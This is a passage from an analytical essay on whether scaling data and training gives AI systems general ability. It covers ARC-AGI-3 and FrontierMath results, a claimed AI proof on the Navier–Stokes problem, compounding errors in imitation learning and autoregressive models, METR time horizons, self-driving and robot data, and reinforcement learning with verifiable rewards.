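If each game needs 200 lines of code and 180 lines can handle both, the second game adds hardly anything new. This is a better definition of novelty than the absence of an exact copy. But the foundation could compare its games only with one another and, more informally, with existing video games, not with whatever Astra had practised on.

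ARC Prize found that Astra, with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation had expected people to still need fewer actions even after AI could finish the games. We would expect this result from a system that learns quickly, but also from a player with long practice at similar games, who needs less exploring to guess the rules.

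Practice probably isn't the whole explanation. Other people designed the private games to differ from anything public, so a skill that carried over to them must be at least somewhat general. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports Chollet's stricter view that general intelligence means solving any new task independently, not being prepared for a wide range of them. The human testers had not prepared for ARC-AGI-3, but like Astra they had earlier experience to draw on, since they were adults who had handled objects and probably played games all their lives.

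### Problems that nobody had solved

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems, comes close to ruling out copied answers. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose writers know the answers but have not published them. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent. Epoch later corrected many faulty problems and issued a new version with 43 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of them (97.6 per cent), according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", and Epoch declared the test exhausted. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, but Epoch withholds some. Astra failed only one problem in the new version, so it missed at most one of the withheld problems.

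Problems that mathematicians have not solved are a harder test. Epoch also tried AI on 68 of the hundreds of problems that Paul Erdős posed. In a run with a fixed budget, the AI solved two, or 3 per cent. That rate is low, but a system that could only repeat its training data would have solved none.

The most famous claim is about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as air and water move. Since the 1930s mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for an answer. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, presents a proof by an unreleased system that such a flow can break down. In the proof a vortex tightens and spins ever faster while its total energy stays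 finite.

About 10,000 copies of the system worked on the problem for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI started the effort after hearing a rumour that two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI acknowledges that they solved that one first.

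Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treats the question as settled, while noting the controversy. But when the proof was announced, no independent mathematician had verified it, and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. The Lean check makes a mistake within the argument very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one the institute posed. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* adds that the proof concerns the institute's statements C and D. These allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, so proving them does not necessarily settle what happens without one.

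On 6 October OpenAI published 722 further manuscripts by the same unreleased model in "Sharing AI progress in mathematics". Many come with Lean proofs. OpenAI warns that the rest could contain errors, and specialists will need a long time to read them all.

If even a few of these results hold, a system trained on the past can solve problems that nobody had solved before, and the strongest form of the critics' conclusion is false. The systems drew on existing mathematics, and the agents in the Navier–Stokes project could consult stored material from the web, but human mathematicians also build on what they have read.

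### What a way of checking makes possible

Mathematics is an unusual case, though, because Hume's problem hardly arises in it. A theorem that follows from the axioms today will still follow from them tomorrow, whereas the bread in Hume's example might stop nourishing people. In that sense, everything needed to settle the Navier–Stokes question was available long before anyone settled it. The difficulty was finding the proof among an enormous number of possible arguments. Success at this is strong evidence that a system can search and combine ideas, but much weaker evidence that it can predict how a changed world will behave.

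Checking also makes rare successes useful. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right, and a system makes 10,000 independent attempts. The chance that at least one is right is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

A mathematician needs a program such as Lean to pick out the one right proof from thousands of wrong ones that may look just as good. The agents in the Navier–Stokes project shared their ideas, so their attempts were far from independent, but they too had room to be wrong many times. Solving an old problem therefore doesn't show that the model's next answer will be reliable, which was the subject of the critics' argument. Reliability matters when there is no chance to make 10,000 guesses, as when a taxi firm has to route its next customer around a bridge that has just closed.

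The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, written before Astra, describes a related limit. Reasoning models could automate work in a field only if they already knew enough about it and the field provided an exact check on their answers. Programming and mathematics meet both conditions. The ARC-AGI-3 games meet them less well, since the player has to discover the rules by acting. Astra's success at these games counters the claim that a model with frozen parameters cannot learn from its own tests. ARC Prize still does not call Astra a general intelligence. Each game has fixed rules, an action always has the same effect in the same situation, and there is a definite way to win.

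Mukunda observes that AI has changed coding, mathematics and weather forecasting, which all have plenty of data, rapid feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Weather is the most telling example because no theorem guarantees tomorrow's temperature, so forecasters have to rely on the past, which is the kind of reasoning Hume questioned. But the physics of the atmosphere stays the same, and each forecast can be checked within days. Cancer treatments have to be tested in living bodies, which takes years. A better model might propose more good candidates, but researchers would still have to wait for the test results to learn which ones worked.

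## How errors build up when a system copies behaviour

A driver at a busy junction gets only one attempt, and each action changes what the driver has to deal with next. Taken literally, the claim that enough data can reproduce any behaviour has to cover long sequences of actions like these.

In imitation learning, a system learns to copy a demonstrator's recorded actions. Suppose the taxi firm now films the road and records how its drivers turn the wheel. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each moment as a separate example, with the view of the road as the input and the driver's action as the output. The resulting network may match the drivers almost perfectly on recordings the firm held back from training. On the road, however, its actions affect its next input. If it drifts half a metre to the right, its camera shows the road from an angle that the firm's careful drivers never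 recorded. This distribution shift, which the system itself caused, makes it more likely to make another mistake and drift further.

### Errors that grow with the square of the length

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a copier chooses the wrong action with probability ε per step in the situations the demonstrator met. If its mistakes had no consequences, it would make Tε of them on average in a task of T steps. But the first mistake may take it somewhere unfamiliar, where it could be wrong at every remaining step. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the task is at most Tε, and that mistake can spoil at most T steps, so the expected number of mistakes is at most

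T²ε.

Suppose the taxi firm's network makes one decision a second and gets one in a thousand wrong. The third column of the table covers the case where, after its first mistake, it gets every decision wrong for the rest of the ride.

| Length of ride | Mistakes without consequences | One mistake spoils the rest | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 seconds | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
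| 400 seconds | 0.4 | 70.5 | 160 |

Each doubling of the ride nearly quadruples the mistakes, although the network's score on recorded driving is 99.9 per cent throughout.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) presents a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

1. Train a copier on the expert's recordings.
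2. Let the copier act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, train again on everything, and repeat.

The expected number of extra mistakes is then roughly uTε, where u is the most extra mistakes one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is now the error rate in situations the copier itself reaches. If u is 5, the 400-second ride has about two extra mistakes instead of as many as 160. If one wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

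Ross and his co-authors tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. A human expert demonstrated the steering, and a very simple controller learned to copy it from the screen. Extra laps by the expert did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the same controller never fell. In Super Mario Bros., a controller trained only on an expert's recorded play often got stuck against obstacles. That expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get past an obstacle from right beside it.

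The critics are right that more data of the same kind may not help. But the controller was not too small, since the same controller succeeded once it had the right examples. Collecting those examples takes the expert's time and, outside a game, involves some danger. The taxi firm would have to let a half-trained network make mistakes in traffic to find out which situations to ask its drivers about.

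### When plain copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that behaviour cloning is often no worse than asking the expert again, although many researchers had taken the quadratic limit to mean that it was inherently worse. A copier first departs from the expert's path in a situation like those in the recordings, because until then it has been on that path. If training makes any departure during a whole task unlikely, it hardly matters how badly the copier would behave after one.

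Training with the logarithmic loss, the kind language models use, achieves this under certain conditions. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and suppose the learner picks one of K policies after n complete demonstrations. Then, except with probability δ, the copier's average payoff falls short of the expert's by at most

8R · ln(2K/δ) / n

where R is the most that the whole task can pay. The length of the task does not appear. Suppose a task pays 1 for success and 0 for failure, a policy takes 1,000 bits to write down (so K is 2¹⁰⁰⁰) and δ is 0.01. With 100,000 demonstrations, the copier's success rate is at most 5.6 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes a hundred steps or ten thousand.

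The result assumes that the network uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, that some setting of those parameters matches the expert exactly, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. If the expert acts partly at random and every step adds to the payoff, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length. In Foster and colleagues' experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the copier do worse relative to the expert.

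Exact agreement is possible when the choices are words or buttons, but no network will match a steering angle to the last decimal place. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, in some systems, a copier's error in use exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task, which is far worse than quadratic growth. This can happen even in systems where small disturbances die away by themselves. The proof applies to copiers that respond smoothly and without randomness, except perhaps for noise that is the same in every situation.

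A slightly wrong reaction can enlarge a deviation that would otherwise have shrunk. If each step multiplies the deviation by 0.9, a one-millimetre deviation soon shrinks to almost nothing. If the copying system's reactions change that factor to 1.1, it grows to nearly 14 metres after 100 steps. Recordings of the expert may not show which reactions are safe, because the expert rarely strayed. In a simulation of one such system, doing nothing eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies.

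This is a worst case, and Foster's walking robot also had continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also found several ways to avoid this build-up of error. One is to collect more varied demonstrations. Another, common in robotics, is action chunking, in which the network chooses several actions at once before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) proves that, in stable systems, long enough chunks keep the build-up within a limit that does not depend on the task's length. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) concludes that the main benefit comes from basing actions on earlier observations, made before the robot had strayed as far from familiar conditions, rather than from making fewer decisions.

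### LeCun's formula for text

A language model also creates its own inputs, since each token it writes becomes part of the text it continues. LeCun (2024) argued on a slide at Harvard that such models are therefore "doomed". If each token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With e = 0.01, a 100-token answer is correct 37 per cent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts. In posts collected on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun added that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. He was still making the argument in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

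Nobody disputes the algebra. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the question is whether real errors are independent and impossible to recover from. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself has called independence a strong assumption.

Recovery makes the biggest difference. Suppose a model that is on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each step, and a model that has gone wrong notices and repairs the mistake with probability r. In a long answer, the chance of being on the right track at any given step settles at

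r / (r + e).

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is 91 per cent, however long the answer is. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) objects that a model cannot roll back an early error by itself. The model cannot erase the token, but it can write that the last line was wrong and continue from the line before, as people do on paper. Whether it does so often enough needs to be tested by experiment.

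Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) offer a less convincing reply in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They argue from earlier studies that only 5 to 10 per cent of tokens are critical, so errors on the rest hardly matter. In an answer of 1,000 tokens with 90 critical ones, a 1 per cent error rate on those 90 gives a 40 per cent chance of success. But concentrating the same number of errors in fewer places doesn't help. If the ten errors expected across the whole answer all fall on the critical tokens, the error rate there is 11 per cent and the chance of success is again well below 0.01 per cent. The argument works only if the number of critical tokens grows more slowly than the length of the answer, which Arbuzov and colleagues assume but have not measured.

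When errors are not independent, they can also build up faster than the formula predicts. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found this on repetitive tasks, and Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found a likely cause in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number, and then named one word at a time. The model had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total, so it needed no plan and no outside knowledge. Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters made almost no mistakes on the first step, but within 15 steps more than half its runs contained a mistake.

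To find out why, the team put wrong answers into the record of the model's earlier answers. The more they added, the more mistakes the model made next. A model trained to continue text will continue a record full of errors with more errors, much as the copier in the racing game got worse near the edge. Larger models lasted longer before going wrong, but they still showed this effect. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show it, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

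The same formula also gives a more hopeful result. If p is the accuracy per step, the longest task a model completes with probability s is

H = ln s / ln p.

For a success rate of one half, the task length H is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9 and 6,931 at 99.99. Gains that look tiny on a short test therefore make much longer tasks possible. Sinha and colleagues tested how many steps models could complete in one go with at least 80 per cent success. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under LeCun's assumptions, GPT-5's result implies an error rate of about one in 10,000 steps. However, the task is artificial, and a model can add the numbers in any order, so it need not work through 2,176 steps in sequence.

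### Tasks measured in hours

METR, which tests AI systems, uses more realistic tasks, mostly in software. It times skilled people on each task, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from 2025. METR has since estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. The January figures implied that the length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of a little over four months, using METR's stricter standard of 80 per cent success.

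These lengths measure human working time, not a model's steps. A correction in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20 per cent, and METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because its tests contain too few tasks that long. Models fail half their attempts at tasks of the stated length. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure per minute of human time, which is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. If so, a model with a horizon of 16 hours would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes.

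A constant failure rate does not fit the data perfectly. It would make the task length for 80 per cent success about a third of the length for 50 per cent, but METR's original study found only about a fifth, which suggests that some short tasks are hard for reasons other than their length. The horizon has also grown more than 250-fold since GPT-4, so even if Ord is right that the success rate falls exponentially with length, that does not put a fixed limit on the length of task a model can do.

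LeCun has a better argument that doesn't need the formula. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that companies can train a model on common questions, but there is always a "long tail" of others on which it may suddenly look stupid. He also says that systems which generate many answers and select the best are no longer pure language models. LeCun aimed the formula at simpler systems than the leading ones of 2026.

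### Cars on real roads

Waymo researchers reported in "ChauffeurNet" (2018) that 30 million examples of expert driving, about 60 days' worth, were not enough for plain behaviour cloning. They altered the recordings so that the car began slightly off course, then trained the network to return to its course and avoid the simulated collisions that these changes produced. Like DAgger, this method teaches the network to recover from errors, but it doesn't require a poorly trained network to drive on real roads.

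More data has helped too. In 2025 Waymo published scaling laws based on about 500,000 hours of driving. The error in predicting how vehicles and pedestrians would move fell along a power law as training compute grew. Larger models also did better in simulations where their own actions affected what happened next, which is the relevant test for compounding errors.

By February 2026 Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without anyone at the wheel. A study by Waymo's own researchers, covering the first 56.7 million, found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on comparable roads. The record on deaths is less informative, because Americans die in crashes only about once in every 100 million miles. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence,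 that it was at least as safe as people. With p as the human death rate per mile, they needed

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

which gave 275 million miles.

Waymo's success does not show that copying is enough, because its cars also rely on laser sensors, detailed maps, remote staff and limited service areas. In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco created an unfamiliar situation in which the traffic lights were dead across a whole district rather than at one junction, and many of the cars stopped at them. Waymo explained that its cars were able to treat dead lights as four-way stops but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and that the outage produced too many requests at once.

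Tesla relies more heavily on scale, with cameras and a network trained on driving by its customers' cars. In 2016 Elon Musk expected regulators around the world to require about 6 billion miles of driving before they approved self-driving cars. In January 2026 he wrote that safe driving without supervision needed roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because reality has a "super long tail of complexity". By then Tesla's customers had driven about 7 billion miles with its software, some 35 times Waymo's total, but they still had to watch the road. Tesla reports far fewer major collisions per mile than the American average, but that figure covers the software and an attentive person together, so it cannot show how the software would do alone. Musk's forecast can at least be tested, although he did not publish a curve from which anyone could derive it.

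### Robots and the missing data

Robots that handle objects have far less data to copy from. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Science Robotics* in 2025 of a "100,000-year data gap", based on how long a person would need to read the text used to train a large language model. No comparable store of robot movements exists. He proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful enough to sell, then collecting data from them as they work.

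The gap is narrowing slowly. In November 2025 the company Generalist AI announced GEN-0, a model trained on 270,000 hours of people and robots handling objects (about 92 years at eight hours a day), with 10,000 more hours added each week. The company reported that the error in predicting the next action fell along a power law as the data grew. However, this error is measured on recorded demonstrations, and Ross and Bagnell's result shows that it may be a poor guide to performance on a long task.

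Tests in unfamiliar places are better evidence. "Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation" (2024) drew on over 40,000 demonstrations and more than 15,000 trials on real robots. Performance with new objects in new places rose roughly as a power law in the number of objects and places in the training data. Once there were enough demonstrations for each, adding more helped little. Robots trained on data that four people gathered in an afternoon succeeded about 90 per cent of the time at each of two simple tasks in new surroundings.

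In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a larger model, π0.5, in homes absent from its training data, where it put away dishes and tidied bedrooms, with some failures. Only about 400 hours of its training data showed mobile robots doing housework, and the rest came from other robots and the web. After training on data from about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well in a new home as a model trained in that home. The homes were new but the chores were familiar, and neither study shows that a robot can copy every behaviour.

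Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. In "Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity" (2025), he pointed out that a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors and that videos of people at work record nothing from them. He cited an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took about four times as long to pick up and light a match. If the right grip depends on a slip that only the fingertips can feel, more video will not reveal it. Brooks's objection does not apply to every task, since π0.5 managed its chores with cameras and simple grippers. Scale might also still work if robots had good touch sensors and somebody recorded the data.

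### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun uses a similar comparison to argue that text alone provides too little data. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, reprinted by HackerNoon, he estimated that a language model trains on 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read it. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about 10¹⁵ bytes have reached the child's visual cortex in that time, 50 times as much data as the training text.

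The estimate depends on how fast the optic nerve carries data. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* notes that a lower published rate would cut the child's total to a tenth. The largest training sets have grown to around 10¹⁴ tokens, or 2 × 10¹⁴ bytes, which is more than that reduced total. Bytes are also a poor measure of what anyone learns, since one second of a child's view of a wall is much like the next. Children born blind receive almost none of this visual data and still learn to talk and reason.

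The comparison is reversed when we count words, and it is also reversed for driving. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 7 billion miles take about 230 million hours, or 2,500 times as long as a sixteen-year-old has been awake. Tesla doesn't train on every mile, so this overstates the difference, but the ratio is in line with Patel's estimate for self-driving cars.

Children also test things for themselves. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes eight-month-olds in high chairs who throw one toy after another on the floor and watch them fall.

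## Whether learning by trial and error rescues the claim

AI companies now train language models partly by trial and error. After pretraining, a model attempts problems, a checker marks the attempts, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It is the best answer defenders of scale have to the complaint that models learn only from past examples, because the model produces its own data.

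### How a model learns from its own attempts

Suppose a problem comes from a mathematics contest, and the trainers know the answer but have no worked solution.

1. The model writes several solutions, say eight. They differ because it chooses each token partly at random.
2. The checker gives each solution a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For a programming problem, the checker runs the code against a set of tests.
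3. The trainers compare each reward with the average for the group.
4. Training raises the probability of the solutions that beat the average and lowers the probability of the others.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a common version of the comparison:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the group's average reward and σ is its standard deviation. If one solution in eight is right, r̄ is 0.125 and σ is about 0.33, so the right solution gets an A of about 2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing.

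The model therefore has to succeed occasionally before it can improve, and pretraining makes that possible. A network that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁴⁷ attempts.

Once successes occur, the data can grow far beyond what people have written. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) reports that AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, started with around 100,000 formal proofs by mathematicians and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, suggests that such data may let companies get past a shortage of good human text fairly smoothly.

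Reinforcement learning also helps in situations that a demonstrator never met, where plain copying fails. Like DAgger, it trains a system on the situations its own actions lead to, but it needs only a final score, whereas DAgger needs an expert to say what to do at each step. This training may be why the reasoning models in Sinha's experiment could ignore earlier mistakes in their record.

### Longer working and the price of each gain

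A model can also do better without further training if it writes out more reasoning before it answers. This uses more inference compute, also called test-time compute. Reinforcement learning and test-time compute are easy to confuse, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning, and the two arrived together in OpenAI's o1.

Dario Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that reinforcement learning shows "the same scaling" as pretraining. He said that other companies had reported that a model's score in mathematics contests rises linearly with the logarithm of training time, and that Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks. He concluded that his 2017 hypothesis, the "Big Blob of Compute", still held.

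Toby Ord had drawn a gloomier conclusion from the same kind of line in October 2025. He read these figures off OpenAI's charts of AIME contest scores.

| What OpenAI increased | Factor | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Working written for each answer | 100 | about 20% to 80% |
| Reinforcement learning for o1 | 100 | about 33% to 66% |
| Reinforcement learning for o1 and then o3 | 10,000 | about 26% to 88% |

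Amodei and Ord can both be right. If C is compute, the line is

score = a + b · log C.

Amodei was talking about its shape and Ord about its slope, b, which is half as steep for reinforcement learning as for longer working. Ten times as much reinforcement learning therefore gives about the same gain as three times as much working. One reason for the shallow slope is that marking an attempt right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, even if the attempt is thousands of tokens long, whereas pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token.

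Ord then estimated how much more compute it would take to get an improvement as large as the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. That step used to take about 100 times as much pretraining compute, and earlier studies suggested that 1,000 times as much test-time compute would produce the same improvement. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as test-time compute, it would take about 1,000,000 times as much.

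The early gains nevertheless took little extra compute, because companies had been using almost none for reinforcement learning. If pretraining uses 1 unit of compute and reinforcement learning 0.01, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10. Once the two use the same amount, as xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested in July 2025, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11. Ord expected that perhaps one more tenfold increase would be possible with little extra compute after GPT-5. After that, progress would have to come mainly from letting models work longer on each task, which customers pay for every time they use the model.

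His estimate relies on a few charts from one company, mostly of scores on a single contest, and some have no numbers on the horizontal axis. Judging by Epoch's index, general progress has not stalled since he wrote. That doesn't refute him, because companies may have found more efficient training methods or spent more on test-time compute, and they rarely publish the breakdown. But it does show that a poor return on one kind of compute need not slow the whole industry. Amodei's claim is just as hard to check, because Anthropic's curves are private. The public charts also plot contest scores, which cannot exceed 100 per cent, so their lines must eventually flatten.

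### New ability or better odds

Training that rewards successful attempts might only make a model produce reliably what it could already produce occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this on open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance is

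1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first 20 per cent of the time and the second 2 per cent of the time. Afterwards, it solves the first 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 10 | 54% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is four times as good for a user who wants one answer, but it can solve a narrower range of problems than it could before the training. Yue's team found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model without the training scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts at a problem. Models without the training could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could. By contrast, training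 a model to copy a stronger model's working did extend the range of problems it could solve.

Lucky guesses could have distorted the comparison. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 per cent of the time. The team therefore read the working for the hardest AIME problems that the untrained model had solved. For five of the six problems they could judge, the model had produced at least one sound solution.

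Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would change the result. In "ProRL" (2025), researchers at Nvidia argued that it does. They trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, with measures to stop it from settling on one way of answering. They reported that it solved some problems the starting model had failed at every attempt, and that it improved most where the starting model had been weakest.

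Later work explains how both results could be right. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a problem the model solves once in eight attempts is already almost certain to be solved within 256. Further training on it cannot raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers more alike, and the model then stops being able to solve some other problems. In their experiment, the last three quarters of the training raised pass@1 from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent and lowered pass@256 from 75.2 to 70.6. Some problems that the model had failed 256 times became solvable during that period, but a larger number that it had been able to solve became unsolvable in 256 attempts.

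Some of this movement may be chance. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row, so it might succeed in a second set of attempts without any training. Stronger evidence is that when Chen's team trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's. The formula Cai gives would make such problems useless for training, but Chen's version gives a wrong answer a reward of −1, so the model can presumably still learn what to avoid.

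Cai and colleagues overcame the same obstacle by using a teacher. In each of three rounds, they chose ten problems that a model first solved only after slightly more than 32 attempts and ten that were slightly too hard for it to solve in 256. They gave the model worked solutions to these problems, then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The method used very little teaching, but it still relied on imitation, and a company that already has the best model has no stronger one to copy.

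*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) makes the distinction between new ability and better odds look less important. A long solution succeeds only if every step does. If a model gets each step right half the time, its chance of solving a 50-step problem is about one in 10¹⁵. If training on shorter problems raises the figure for each step to 90 per cent, the chance rises to about 0.5 per cent, and 256 attempts will probably include a success. The model can then solve problems that were out of reach before, without having learned any new kind of step.

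Evidence from inside the networks is also mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features linked to reasoning that seemed to appear during the training, and others that the training only strengthened. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that the training changed what a model wrote but did not reshape its internal representation of arithmetic errors. The two papers examined different things, so their findings don't contradict each other.

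Before trial-and-error training begins, a language model already gives every possible text some probability, however small, so strictly speaking nothing it later writes is wholly new to it. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would find the right solution given an astronomical number of attempts. The claim about scale depends on whether the process can continue, with each round of training bringing the next set of problems within reach. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary training is good at making reliable solutions more reliable, and that preserving rare solutions and discovering new ones are separate jobs. On this evidence, continued progress is possible but not automatic. The experiments on small open models don't set a limit for the leading systems, whose recent results in mathematics are hard to describe as solutions that pretraining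 had supplied and later training only made more likely.

### A different principle

Amodei regards reinforcement learning as part of the same programme as pretraining. Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Sutton regard it as a different principle. They accept that a system can become competent at many tasks by copying people, but say it probably cannot go far beyond them this way, because new theorems and inventions are not in the data. They write that a system that had learned to reason only from the people of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world.

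Silver and Sutton want systems that learn throughout their lives by acting in the world and receiving rewards based on the results. If an expert marks a plan before anyone has tried it, the system gets no credit for merits the expert can't recognise. A health assistant could instead learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate. Silver and Sutton think today's technology, "with appropriately chosen algorithms", is already a strong enough foundation for such systems.

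Sutton was harsher about language models in *Richard Sutton*, his September 2025 conversation with Patel. He said that they learn what a person would say and have no goal in the world, so they get no feedback on whether an action was right. Patel suggested that imitation could provide the starting point, since a model that already gets some answers right can then learn from experience. Sutton replied that researchers who start from human knowledge have always failed to move beyond it, and that AlphaZero improved on its predecessor by learning without human games.

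Patel has the better argument on this point, at least for now. AlphaZero could start from nothing because it played against itself, so it had wins to learn from even when both sides played badly. A system that tries to prove a theorem at random has no such source of early successes. Sutton admitted that starting from human knowledge need not fail in principle, and he bases his case against it on a pattern in the history of the field.

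Sutton's remark about mathematics is harder to answer. When Patel cited the gold medals that language models had won at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton said that working out the consequences of assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. A proof checker can mark a million attempts overnight, far more than a laboratory could test in that time.

### Where nothing can mark the answer

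A slightly unreliable checker does the most harm on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 1 per cent of wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, 99 per cent of its rewarded answers are right. If the model is right once in a thousand attempts, only about 9 per cent are, and training mostly reinforces mistakes. A set of tests that works well for training on routine programming may therefore work badly on problems the model rarely solves.

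Other goals have a clear outcome that comes too late. Patel gave the example of a start-up that pays off after ten years. Sutton's answer was temporal difference learning, one of his own inventions. The system learns a value, V, which predicts the eventual outcome from the present state, and treats a change in the prediction as an immediate signal:

δ = r + V(next state) − V(present state).

If capturing a piece raises a chess program's estimated chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.6, then δ is 0.1 and the program can reinforce the move at once. This works well in chess, where a program can finish millions of games and correct its estimates, but nobody can correct estimates about start-ups by running a million of them for ten years each.

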